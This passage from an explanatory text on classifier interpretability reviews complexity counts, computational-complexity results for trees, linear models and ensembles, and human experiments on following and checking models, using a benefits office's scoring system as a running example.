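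Billa and colleagues write that their counts provide "consistent, quantifiable bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model. The counts are consistent and quantifiable, but the study had no human participants, so it cannot establish that they set bounds on anyone's effort.

### Why use proxies for comprehension?

All of these counts measure a model's size, which does not show whether people understand it. The counts are the same for the points table with plain names and the one with code names. Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found almost no links between the researchers who counted parts and those who surveyed users. Those who counted parts did not check their counts against people's answers, and those who surveyed users did not try to derive counts from the answers. A short model may also fail to persuade its intended users.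 Bibal and Frénay cite an observation that doctors may reject a small, readable tree because they think it oversimplifies complex medical situations.

The best argument for counts is that they can measure interpretability during training. A training procedure compares thousands of candidate models and requires a measure for each, and Wu and colleagues' networks require one at every step. People could not make so many judgments, and their answers would vary from day to day. A count takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. For this reason, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the number of features as a popular and often suitable proxy for interpretability.

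A designer can use counts in training by adding a penalty to the loss, setting a firm limit, or producing a range of models to choose from. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) lets the designer limit the number of features in a tree or the number of times it tests a particular one. Molnar and colleagues produced a range of models to predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from their chemistry. They searched for models that did well on error and on all three of their measures at once, and found 27, four of which show the trade-offs.

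| Model | Average error | Features | Interaction strength | Main-effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, deep | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, shallow | 0.52 | 11 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

With such a table, a designer can see that going from the most accurate model to a purely additive one with straight-line effects adds 0.17 points to the average error, and decide whether that increase is acceptable. The search needed numerical measures of complexity to produce these alternatives.

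This reply justifies using counts to design models and to set limits that an inspector can check, but not as evidence that people will find a model easier to follow. Counts are more convincing as grounds for rejecting a model than for approving one. An assessor can safely conclude that nobody will follow a classifier unaided if it needs hundreds of parts in every permitted form, but a classifier with four parts may still confuse its audience. To reject a model this way, however, the assessor has to know that no shorter form exists, and finding the shortest form can be hard even for a computer with full access to the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) uses this kind of difficulty as a measure itself, comparing families of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions.

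## Are questions about a linear or rule-based classifier easy to answer?

Claimants and auditors usually want to know something more specific than a model's size, such as what would have changed a decision. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues compare families of models by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. If a computer can answer a question quickly for every decision tree but not for every neural network, they count trees as more interpretable than networks with respect to that question. They wanted to find out whether common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, have a mathematical counterpart. They do not present their approach as the definitive notion of interpretability.

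### Four questions about a claim

The city office's score can illustrate the four questions they study.

| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change: how few features must change to flip the decision? | A claim with all four features (8 points) | Two. Without the income change and the missing document, 3 points remain |
| Checking a reason: do these facts fix the result, whatever the other features are? | Income changed, irregular hours | Yes, they already give 4 points |
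| Smallest sufficient reason: what is the shortest list of facts that fixes the result? | A claim with none of the features | Two facts: no income change and no missing document, since the other features give at most 3 points |
| Counting completions: how many ways of filling in a partial record give this result? | The office knows only that income changed | 7 of the 8 possible claims go to review |

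A set of facts is a sufficient reason if it fixes the result whatever the other features are. The complete record always qualifies, so only shorter reasons are informative. A sufficient reason is irreducible if dropping any fact would make it insufficient, but an irreducible reason need not be the smallest. For the claim with none of the features, "no missing document, no earlier correction and regular hours" is irreducible, because the total can't exceed 3 points with these facts but could reach 4 if any one were dropped. This reason has three facts, while the smallest sufficient reason has two.

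### Fast methods and exhaustive search

With four features, a clerk can answer all these questions by checking each of the sixteen possible claims, but a hundred features allow about 10³⁰ claims, too many even for a computer to check. Complexity theory classifies problems by whether there is a method that avoids checking every case.

The class P contains the yes/no problems that some method always solves quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. A "yes" can be checked by adding up the right numbers, but no known method finds them quickly for every list. Subset-sum is NP-complete, which means that a fast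 method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, so the results below assume that P and NP differ, as most researchers believe.

For other problems, "no" is the answer with easily checked evidence. Checking a reason is one of these problems, because a single claim that matches the stated facts but gets the other class refutes the reason. The hardest problems of this type are coNP-complete. Counting problems involve finding how many solutions exist, and the hardest of them, called #P-complete, are probably harder still. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy.

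Barceló and colleagues call one family of models strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is in a lower complexity class for the first family than for the second.

### Where trees and linear classifiers trade places

The paper's results cover classifiers with yes/no features. The results for trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, which are decision graphs where paths can merge but no path tests the same feature twice.

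| Question | Trees and their generalisation | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Researchers believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard. Questions about networks are the hardest because networks can represent any logical formula, so these questions include hard questions about formulas.

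For a linear classifier, a program can find the smallest change that would alter the result by ranking the features by how far flipping each would move the total towards the other class, then flipping them in that order until the class changes. For the claim with 8 points, it removes the income change, which leaves 5, and then the missing document, which leaves 3. The program can use the same ranking to find the smallest sufficient reason, by keeping the facts that count most and stopping when the rest can no longer change the result.

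For a tree, the program can compare the claim with each path to the other class and count the answers that differ. Counting completions is easy too, because each leaf covers a known number of claims. In the office's tree, the three leaves for review after an income change cover 4, 2 and 1 claims, for a total of 7, as in the table.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find in a tree, because it has to rule out every path to the other class. For the claim with none of the features, four paths lead to review. To rule them out, the reason must include at least one fact from each of these pairs:

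- income change or missing document
- income change or earlier correction
- income change or irregular hours
- missing document or earlier correction

It is enough that income has not changed and no document is missing. In general, though, choosing the fewest facts that cover every path is NP-complete. An irreducible reason is much easier to find. The program starts with the whole record and drops facts one at a time as long as the rest still suffice. If it drops the income fact first, it ends with the three-fact reason given earlier, but if it drops the working hours and then the earlier correction, it ends with the two-fact reason.

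Linear classifiers are therefore more interpretable than trees for finding smallest sufficient reasons, but less interpretable for counting. However, "fast" is relative to the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than an equivalent linear classifier. The checklist of eleven signs, for example, has 924 leaves when written as a tree.

Counting, too, is hard for linear classifiers only when the weights are long numbers. With small whole-number weights, a program can add one feature at a time and record how many claims reach each total. After an income change, the office's eight possible claims have totals of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and seven of them reach the threshold. For a hundred features worth at most 10 points each, this method takes about 100,000 additions instead of checking 10³⁰ claims separately. Barceló and colleagues prove that such a shortcut exists for linear classifiers,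 and that a program can quickly approximate the count even with long weights. For neural networks, counting stays hard even with small weights, and under standard assumptions no program can quickly produce a good approximation.

They also show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 with respect to the smallest change, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further unproved assumption holds.

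### Whole models and additive curves

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this framework from single decisions to the whole model. An auditor might ask whether a feature ever affects the result. This can be hard to answer even for a points table. In the office's score, irregular hours matter only if the other features add up to exactly 3. In a long table with large weights, finding out whether some combination adds up to the required number is the subset-sum problem again. A non-zero weight does not show that a feature can change a decision. If the office raised all the other weights to 4, the 1 point for irregular hours would never matter.

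*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies the same kinds of question for generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve. If every feature has a few fixed values, a program can try them all to find the highest and lowest points of each curve. It can then check a reason, find the smallest reason and find the smallest change in polynomial time, whatever produced the curves. Exact counting and deciding whether a feature ever matters remain hard, although counting becomes easy when the weights are small.

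With continuous features, or whole numbers from a very wide range, the difficulty depends on the type of curve. The three easy questions stay in P for smooth curves made of simple polynomials. They become hard if a neural network or a large collection of trees computes each curve, because finding the curve's highest point can be hard. A chart would show that point approximately, but it could miss a narrow spike between plotted values. The theorems concern exact answers, so they do not rule out such charts being useful.

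The paper also finds that a model's class can be harder to explain than its score. Shapley values divide an output among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order of revealing them. For the office's score, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, irregular hours contribute half a point, which is the weight of 1 times the difference between 1 and the average value of 0.5. When each feature takes one of a few fixed values, Shapley values are easy to compute for an additive model's score, but computing them for its class is #P-complete.

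### Two linear classifiers or a few trees

An ensemble combines several models by a vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how the number and size of the models affect how easy these questions are to answer.

| Question | Ensemble of linear classifiers | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a reason | coNP-complete with two | P for any fixed number |
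| Smallest change | NP-complete with two | P for any fixed number |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five | NP-hard with one |
| Counting completions | #P-complete with one | Polynomial time for any fixed number |

The five in the table is the number of linear classifiers their proof uses to reach the higher complexity class. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already hard with two linear classifiers, because checking whether a reason with no facts suffices means checking whether the result is always the same.

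The proof for two linear classifiers uses the subset-sum problem. Suppose the office gives two classifiers the same weights. One votes for review if the total is at most 3, and the other if it is at least 5. A tie means review. For any total except 4, exactly one of them votes for review, so the claim goes to review. If the total is 4, both vote against. Checking whether every claim goes to review therefore means checking whether any set of the weights adds up to exactly 4. Here the weights for an income change and irregular hours do, but with a hundred features and thirty-digit weights, the search could be infeasible.

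This result depends on weights with many digits. For two scoring systems with small whole-number points, a program can record the possible pairs of totals, much as it records the possible totals for one system. The theorem is therefore no reason to avoid combining two such systems. However, counting remains hard even with small weights if the number of linear classifiers can grow.

For trees, a program can try every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 20 leaves each have 8,000 combinations, but ten such trees have about ten trillion. Even if a question is in P for any fixed number of trees, the work can grow very quickly with each added tree, so the result is of little use for a forest of hundreds. Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that all these questions stay hard even when each model in the ensemble is very small, if the number of models can grow.

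They advise designers who want computable explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. This helps the software that searches for explanations, but a person may find a deep tree harder to read.

### Superfluous tests in trees

The path through a tree, which people often treat as the explanation of a decision, can include answers that the decision did not depend on. In the office's tree, a claim with a missing document and an earlier correction but no change of income goes to review after three tests, although the missing document and the earlier correction are together sufficient. A letter that listed all three answers would be accurate, but the claimant might conclude that a stable income had counted against them.

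Five of the seven paths in this tree contain at least one superfluous test, although no equivalent tree has fewer leaves. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, also found superfluous tests in between 55% and 75% of the paths in published trees from methods that search for the best small tree. One tree for tic-tac-toe positions had a path with five tests, two of which were enough to determine the class.

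Izza and colleagues also prove that better training cannot always remove the problem. Suppose the office reviews every claim that shows at least one of eleven warning signs. A tree has to test the signs in some order, so a claim that shows only the last sign tested goes through eleven tests, even though that sign alone is a sufficient reason for review. The same happens with any number of signs, so a path can be longer than the shortest reason by any factor.

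They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. The definition adopted here does not exclude them, because a person can still follow a path from question to leaf, and the answers on that path always form a correct sufficient reason. The result does undermine the narrower assumption that every answer on the path contributed to the decision.

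### Rule lists and overlapping rules

In a rule list, the conditions of the rule that applied may not even be a sufficient reason. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) gives an example with six yes/no features and two classes. The first rule assigns class 1 if features 1 and 3 are present, and the second assigns class 0 if features 2, 4 and 6 are present. A case with only features 2, 4 and 6 is assigned class 0 by the second rule. But those three features do not guarantee class 0, because a case that also had features 1 and 3 would meet the first rule and be assigned class 1.

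The irreducible reason for this case is that features 4 and 6 are present and feature 3 is absent. Feature 2 isn't needed because a later rule also assigns class 0 to cases with features 4 and 6. The reason leaves out a condition of the rule that applied and includes a feature that the rule doesn't mention. To find it, a person has to examine the rules before and after the one that applied.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change to the features could alter a rule list's result is NP-complete. A rule applies only if no earlier rule does, and in a long list these requirements can be as hard to satisfy together as an arbitrary logical formula.

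They propose to call a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it and find a reason that is sufficient and irreducible. In their experiments, a program removed superfluous facts from the explanation a person might read off a model. For trees, this explanation was the whole path. For rule lists, it was the rule that applied plus one failed condition from each earlier rule. On the datasets with the most redundancy, the program removed an average of about 60% of the facts for trees from one commercial tool and about 50% for rule lists. Many datasets contained cases with nothing to remove. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path were superfluous.

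They conclude that even models people regard as interpretable need computed explanations. They still see good reasons to use such models, because programs can explain them efficiently. The evidence for redundancy is strong, but they did not test whether people can find shorter reasons on their own. Their claim that most people could not is plausible for long rule lists and a path with 19 tests, but less so for the office's four features.

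When rules have no fixed order, two rules that assign different classes may apply to the same case. If one rule sends every claim with a missing document to review and another passes every claim with regular hours, a claim with a missing document and regular hours satisfies both. Some further procedure has to settle the conflict, so neither rule alone explains the result.

*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) measured how often this could happen in rule sets from two widely used tools, Orange and Boomer. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% overlapped for Orange and 99% for Boomer. Boomer's rules overlap by design, because it combines many of them to improve accuracy, but the overlap means that a person cannot take one rule as the reason for a decision.

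Siala and colleagues also looked for conditions that a designer could delete without changing the classifier. Some conditions are already implied by others in the same rule, as "over 18" is implied by "over 65". Others can be deleted because other rules for the same class already cover the cases that the deletion would add. For trees, they treated each path as a rule. They found at least one condition of this second kind in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a software library, and the analysis of the other 21 ran out of time. On average, 33% of the conditions in those 175 trees were of this kind. A tool that searches for optimal trees produced fewer such conditions. They occurred in 135 of 177 trees and made up an average of 10% of the conditions in those 135.

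They find that a person can safely read a rule as an explanation if no rules that assign different classes overlap and no rule or condition is redundant. The conditions of any rule that applies then form an irreducible sufficient reason. The office's four rules for review and three for passing meet this standard, but its tree does not, because the path for a missing document and an earlier correction includes an unnecessary test of income.

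### Small models and worst cases

Hardness theorems concern the worst cases in a family of models with no size limit, so they have little bearing on small models. With twelve yes/no features, the limit suggested earlier, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason for any claim by trying every subset of facts with every completion. An ordinary computer can easily do the required checks, which number at most 3¹² = 531,441. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on the worst case and suggest looking for parameters that better describe how hard a family is to interpret in practice.

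Questions about even large models may be easier to answer than the theorems suggest. In experiments by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, removing redundant facts took a small fraction of a second per case on a laptop, although the problem is hard in theory for rule lists. But they sought irreducible reasons, and finding the smallest ones could take longer.

The definition also leaves out much of what makes a model hard for a person to understand. A program can quickly count completions in a tree with a million leaves, even though nobody could read the tree. Like a count of parts, the definition ignores whether the features have plain names.

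The theorems are more useful for deciding how to divide work between a program and a person. A program can search for a short reason, and a clerk can then check it against the model. If the reason is a missing document and an earlier correction, the clerk adds 2 + 2 = 4 in the points table and sees that no other feature can lower the total. With the tree, the clerk must confirm that each of the three paths to passing contradicts one of the two facts. For the checklist of eleven signs, checking a tree would involve 462 paths, while the points table would still need one sum.

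## What happens when people are tested on linear and rule-based classifiers?

Only an experiment can show whether a clerk can check a computed reason against the model. To measure understandability, researchers give members of the intended audience a task and score the results. In such experiments, people have generally followed small decision trees better than small neural networks or sums with decimal weights. Seeing how a model works has not reliably helped them notice its mistakes.

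### Tasks that measure understanding

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding by what a person can do with a system. Philosophers, psychologists and education researchers already describe understanding in terms of abilities, and an experimenter can observe whether someone has an ability. The proposal includes six groups of abilities.

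| Ability | Example from the city office |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | A clerk knows that a score of 4 means the claim goes to review |
| Assessing | An official notices that a review makes no sense because the claimant's pay never changed |
| Predicting | A clerk works out the class of a new claim |
| Intervening | A claimant finds a change that would let the claim pass |
| Explaining | An official tells a claimant how the points led to the review |
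| Designing | A developer builds a scoring system that meets set requirements for accuracy and fairness |

The list runs roughly from the least to the most demanding ability, but a person can have a harder one without an easier one. An official may explain the sum perfectly and still know too little about benefits to judge whether the review is appropriate. People in different roles also need different abilities. Speith and colleagues use the example of a company that ranks job applicants with an AI system. A rejected applicant needs to assess whether her sex influenced the ranking. An auditor also has to predict whether the system will keep treating groups fairly, and a developer has to intervene if she finds that it does not.

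Most experiments on linear and rule-based classifiers test people's ability to predict, and some test their ability to assess or intervene. Speith and colleagues know of none that tests the ability to design. Their scheme sets no pass mark for any of these abilities, so an office that adopted it would have to decide how many correct answers are enough.

Researchers can also ask people how well they understand a model, which is easy but measures only their opinion. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's attempts to explain everyday objects with diagrams showed that they had consistently overestimated their understanding of those objects.

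Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, who study programs that learn logical rules, used a stricter test, which Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) turn into a definition in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. One model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the task's domain. Muggleton's team also measured how long people needed to inspect a rule and whether they could give it a fitting name.

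The definition is easy to apply, but the result depends on the mix of cases. If nine claims in ten pass without review, a clerk who ignores the model and always answers "pass" will be wrong 10% of the time, whatever the model is. Two models would then appear equally comprehensible even though the clerk had followed neither. Experimenters can avoid this by showing equal numbers of cases from each class, but the error rate then no longer reflects the clerk's ordinary work.

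### Following trees, tables, sums and networks

In a 2011 experiment by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, people rated decision trees as more understandable than sets of rules. Another experiment that year, by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, compared trees and rules with decision tables, which are grids that show the class for each combination of conditions. In a credit-scoring task, people preferred the tables and made fewer mistakes with them, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

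Neither result settles which form is best. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables in the context of games. A table listing every combination for the city office would have sixteen columns, and each additional yes/no feature would double that number, so an advantage for small tables may not last as they grow. Later papers also disagree about what Allahyari and Lavesson found on size. Lage and colleagues cite that work as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable, while another team cites it as evidence that people understand complex models less well.

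Whether rules are ordered seems to affect how well people understand a classifier. In a 2016 experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, people were faster and more accurate at describing where a classifier's decisions change when they were given unordered rules rather than a rule list. This fits the earlier finding that the rule that applies in a list may not be a sufficient reason for the decision by itself.

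In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to compare decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. Each person received one model of each type, in random order. The models gave a yes/no output from two, three or five features, which had letters instead of names. Participants first worked out the output for one case. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output.

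People followed the tree on a diagram. For the other two models, a form led them through every multiplication and addition. In the second task they could see their earlier calculations, but the form had no blanks for redoing them, so they had to reason about the effect of the change. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and half of the changes altered the class, so guessing would give the right answer about half the time on each task. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

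| Model | Right output | Right output after a change | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

With the network, people predicted the effect of a change no better than chance. They did significantly better with trees than with logistic regression on both tasks. On the first task, the difference between logistic regression and the network could be due to chance, perhaps because the forms looked very similar.

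Slack and colleagues regard people's ability to perform these tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable. In their example, a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score may want to check the calculation and argue about how much a small correction to the client's record would change the score.

The poor result for logistic regression does not show that people would do badly with a points table. Participants had to multiply numbers such as −220 and −0.09, add up the results and then compute

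1 ÷ (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and check whether it was above 0.5. That last calculation was unnecessary, since the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above 0. A scoring system avoids both the decimals and the exponent. The city office's clerk only has to add 3, 2, 2 and 1, so trees might have little or no advantage over such a table. The result for trees is also a warning, because almost a quarter of the answers were wrong although people only had to compare numbers and follow arrows.

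In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) used more realistic materials and got a different result. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The education group saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The real estate group saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which houses to inspect.

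Each participant used one interpretable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one black box. Some saw the black box alone, and others saw it with SHAP, a post-hoc method based on the Shapley values described earlier. One task was predicting how the model would classify a particular student or house. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes. Participants in education did best with the unexplained black box, and those in real estate did best with the black box and SHAP.

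The two experiments tested different abilities. Slack and colleagues' participants could not know what the letters stood for, so they could only calculate. Bell and colleagues' participants knew that the features included a student's absences and past failures, and for every model they also saw a list of each feature's overall importance. A teacher could use this list and some experience of schools to guess which students the model would predict to fail, without following any calculation. Similarly, Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works.

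A correct guess of this kind may be enough for someone who needs a rough idea of a model's behaviour, but it would not let a claimant check a sum. The experiment also doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally understandable. Each person predicted only one output per model, so chance strongly affected individual scores, and a difference can exist without being statistically significant.

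Bell and colleagues suggest that the tree diagrams and formulas confused people by giving them too much information. Participants reported being confused in a third of cases, and found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes. In the education group, confused people did much worse at predicting outputs, except with the unexplained black box. People who were not confused did best, and additional information appeared to help them. Some of the groups compared had as few as 14 people. Difficulty predicting the outputs could also have caused the confusion, rather than the reverse.

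### Which parts of a model slow people down?

The counts described earlier, such as leaves, conditions and path lengths, are useful proxies for understandability only if they predict how people perform. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues complained that most training methods measured comprehensibility by counts such as the number of leaves, despite evidence against such measures. They then tested the structure of trees directly in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016).

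In that study, 69 people answered 98 questions about trees, with tasks that included classifying a case and checking a statement about the tree. The most important influence was question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. In the city office's tree, a claim with no change of income and no missing document requires answering two of the tree's questions, while a claim with only a change of income and irregular hours requires answering four. The other leaves do not affect either path.

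Piltaver and colleagues proposed two new measures that their data supported. One is a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each leaf is weighted by the share of cases that reach it, this sum is the average path length that Wu and colleagues used as a penalty in training. The other is a weighted sum of the number of branches along each path, which matters for trees whose questions have more than two answers.

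Slack and colleagues tested the number of operations a computer performs to classify one case as a measure that applies to every type of model. For trees, this number depends on the depth of the leaf the case reaches. In their example, a case takes three operations per question plus two, so one that reaches a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. The city office's tree would take between 8 and 14.

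People needed more time as the number of operations rose. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees, but showed no clear trend within logistic regression or neural networks. Those models varied little in size, which may have hidden a trend. Some people spent more than 30 minutes working through a neural network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than its size.

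Two related teams tested rules by changing one part of the text and measuring what happened. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Lage and colleagues later recruited 900. Both teams wrote rules by hand about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens should receive, so that participants could not answer from experience. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables to certain aliens in rainy weather.

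Narayanan and colleagues asked participants only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. Lage and colleagues also asked participants to choose a recommendation themselves, and to say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right. The table gives the estimated effect on response time, with each range covering the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
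|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 s slower | 1.0 to 1.2 s slower |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 to 1.7 s slower | 1.6 to 2.4 s slower |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 s slower | 5.9 to 6.0 s slower |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 s slower | 0.9 to 1.9 s slower |
| Writing concepts out in each rule instead of defining them separately | 12 to 15 s faster | 8 to 13 s faster |

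Some of the smaller effects are not statistically significant, including both of Lage and colleagues' estimates for repetition. The effect of an extra line is about three times as large in the first experiment as in the second, so these figures are not reliable enough to calculate how long a clerk will take. Still, in both experiments an extra concept adds more time than an extra line, and repetition adds little.

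A "new concept" here is a group of conditions that appears in several rules. The city office could define "paperwork problem" as a missing document or an earlier correction, and then write the rule "review if income changed and there is a paperwork problem". The rule is shorter, but the reader has to look up the definition. People were faster when the rules repeated the full conditions, even though this made the lines longer. Both teams had expected separate definitions to help.

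The result may depend on how strange the concepts are. In one example, "windy" meant that an alien was checking the news or coughing. An official who used the term "paperwork problem" every day would soon stop looking it up. Lage and colleagues cite another experiment in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made a program faster to follow. But every special term is new to a claimant who reads one letter from the office, so the letter should probably state the conditions in full.

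In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Claimants need to reason about changes in this way when they want to know what would have let their claim pass.

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, more complex rules slowed participants down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. However, participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they could take extra time to avoid mistakes. Lage and colleagues also excluded everyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 participants. A clerk with only a minute for each claim might make more errors when the rules are more complex.

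These experiments give some support to average path length and the number of new concepts as proxies for the effort of classifying one case, and less support to the number of leaves. The questions mostly concerned single cases, however, so the number of leaves would still matter to an auditor who has to read the whole tree. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, still describe research on measures of understandability as fragmented. Their framework, which they have not tested on people, includes the memory needed to hold related elements in mind at once. That memory demand could explain why separate definitions slow readers down.

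Another option is to learn from people what makes a tree hard to understand and use that during training. In 2023, *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* reported that trees built with a model of users' comprehension significantly improved both understanding and classification performance, including on data about Crohn's disease. Such a measure could guide training, as counts do, but would be based on evidence from users.

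### Questions about the whole model

Bell and colleagues also asked participants which feature was most important to the model overall. People did best with linear regression and with the black box with SHAP explanations, and worst with the decision tree. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, although the researchers had told them how important each feature was.

The position of a question in a decision tree can mislead people about a feature's importance, because one feature has to come first even when all of them count equally. A list of feature importance would show importance better than the diagram, but the diagram is what lets a person classify a case.

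The scores are probably too low for all the models. Participants saw one student or house together with the question, and some named the feature that mattered most for that case instead of for the model as a whole. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this. Their SHAP result also depended on the top feature in a case's explanation almost always being the top feature overall. In a model where the two often differ, an auditor who generalised from single explanations would make mistakes.

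### Noticing when the model is wrong

Officials are supposed to catch a classifier's mistakes, and a common argument is that showing them how it works will help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this argument in four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear model. The model produced a price instead of a class, but people could follow it as they would a scoring system, by adding up the contribution of each feature.

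Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or just its predictions. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

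As the researchers had expected, people guessed the model's predictions best when they saw a formula with two features and their weights. People who saw a formula with eight features guessed worst, even worse than those who saw no formula.

Seeing the short formula did not make people follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, adjusting the model's predictions made people's estimates less accurate. People with any version of the model still did better than a group without one.

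The model's prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it valued the bathrooms alone at $1,050,000. People corrected this prediction less if they could see the model's weights, which is the more important result for officials. The second experiment reduced all prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and the result was the same.

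In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned that a model existed. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the mistake as well as the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that making an estimate first had led them to notice it. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights had often just calculated the model's inflated price themselves.

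The fourth experiment removed the step where people guessed the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own calculation cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This fits the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

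The researchers found the unusual apartments by looking at the weights and realising that the model would overvalue bathrooms. An auditor or developer with time to study a formula can do the same, so these experiments are not an argument for hiding the model from everyone. The officials are more like the participants, who had to judge one case after another. The city office could ask them to judge a claim before it shows them the points, or mark claims with rare combinations of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both measures but did not test them in real decisions.

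Explanations that highlight parts of the input have also failed to protect people from bad advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports an experiment in which 143 students judged résumés. Some received advice with a heatmap showing which parts of the résumé had influenced it. Wrong advice harmed the students' performance, and the heatmaps made no significant difference, even without a time limit. This is weaker evidence about scoring systems than the apartment experiments, because a heatmap doesn't give people a sum or a rule to check. But together with Buçinca and colleagues' experiments on meals, it suggests that offices should test separately whether people can detect errors, instead of inferring this from their ability to predict an output.

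### Comprehensible and plausible models

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties that discussions of interpretability often combine. A model is comprehensible if people can apply it correctly. It is justifiable to the extent that it agrees with what they already know. It is plausible if they accept it as a convincing explanation.

For example, anyone can apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted an explanation of the forecast.

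Training methods usually favour short rules, partly because these are less likely to reflect chance patterns in the data. Designers often assume that people also prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments about learned rules from 390 people online, covering four topics. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and on two topics people tended to prefer longer ones.

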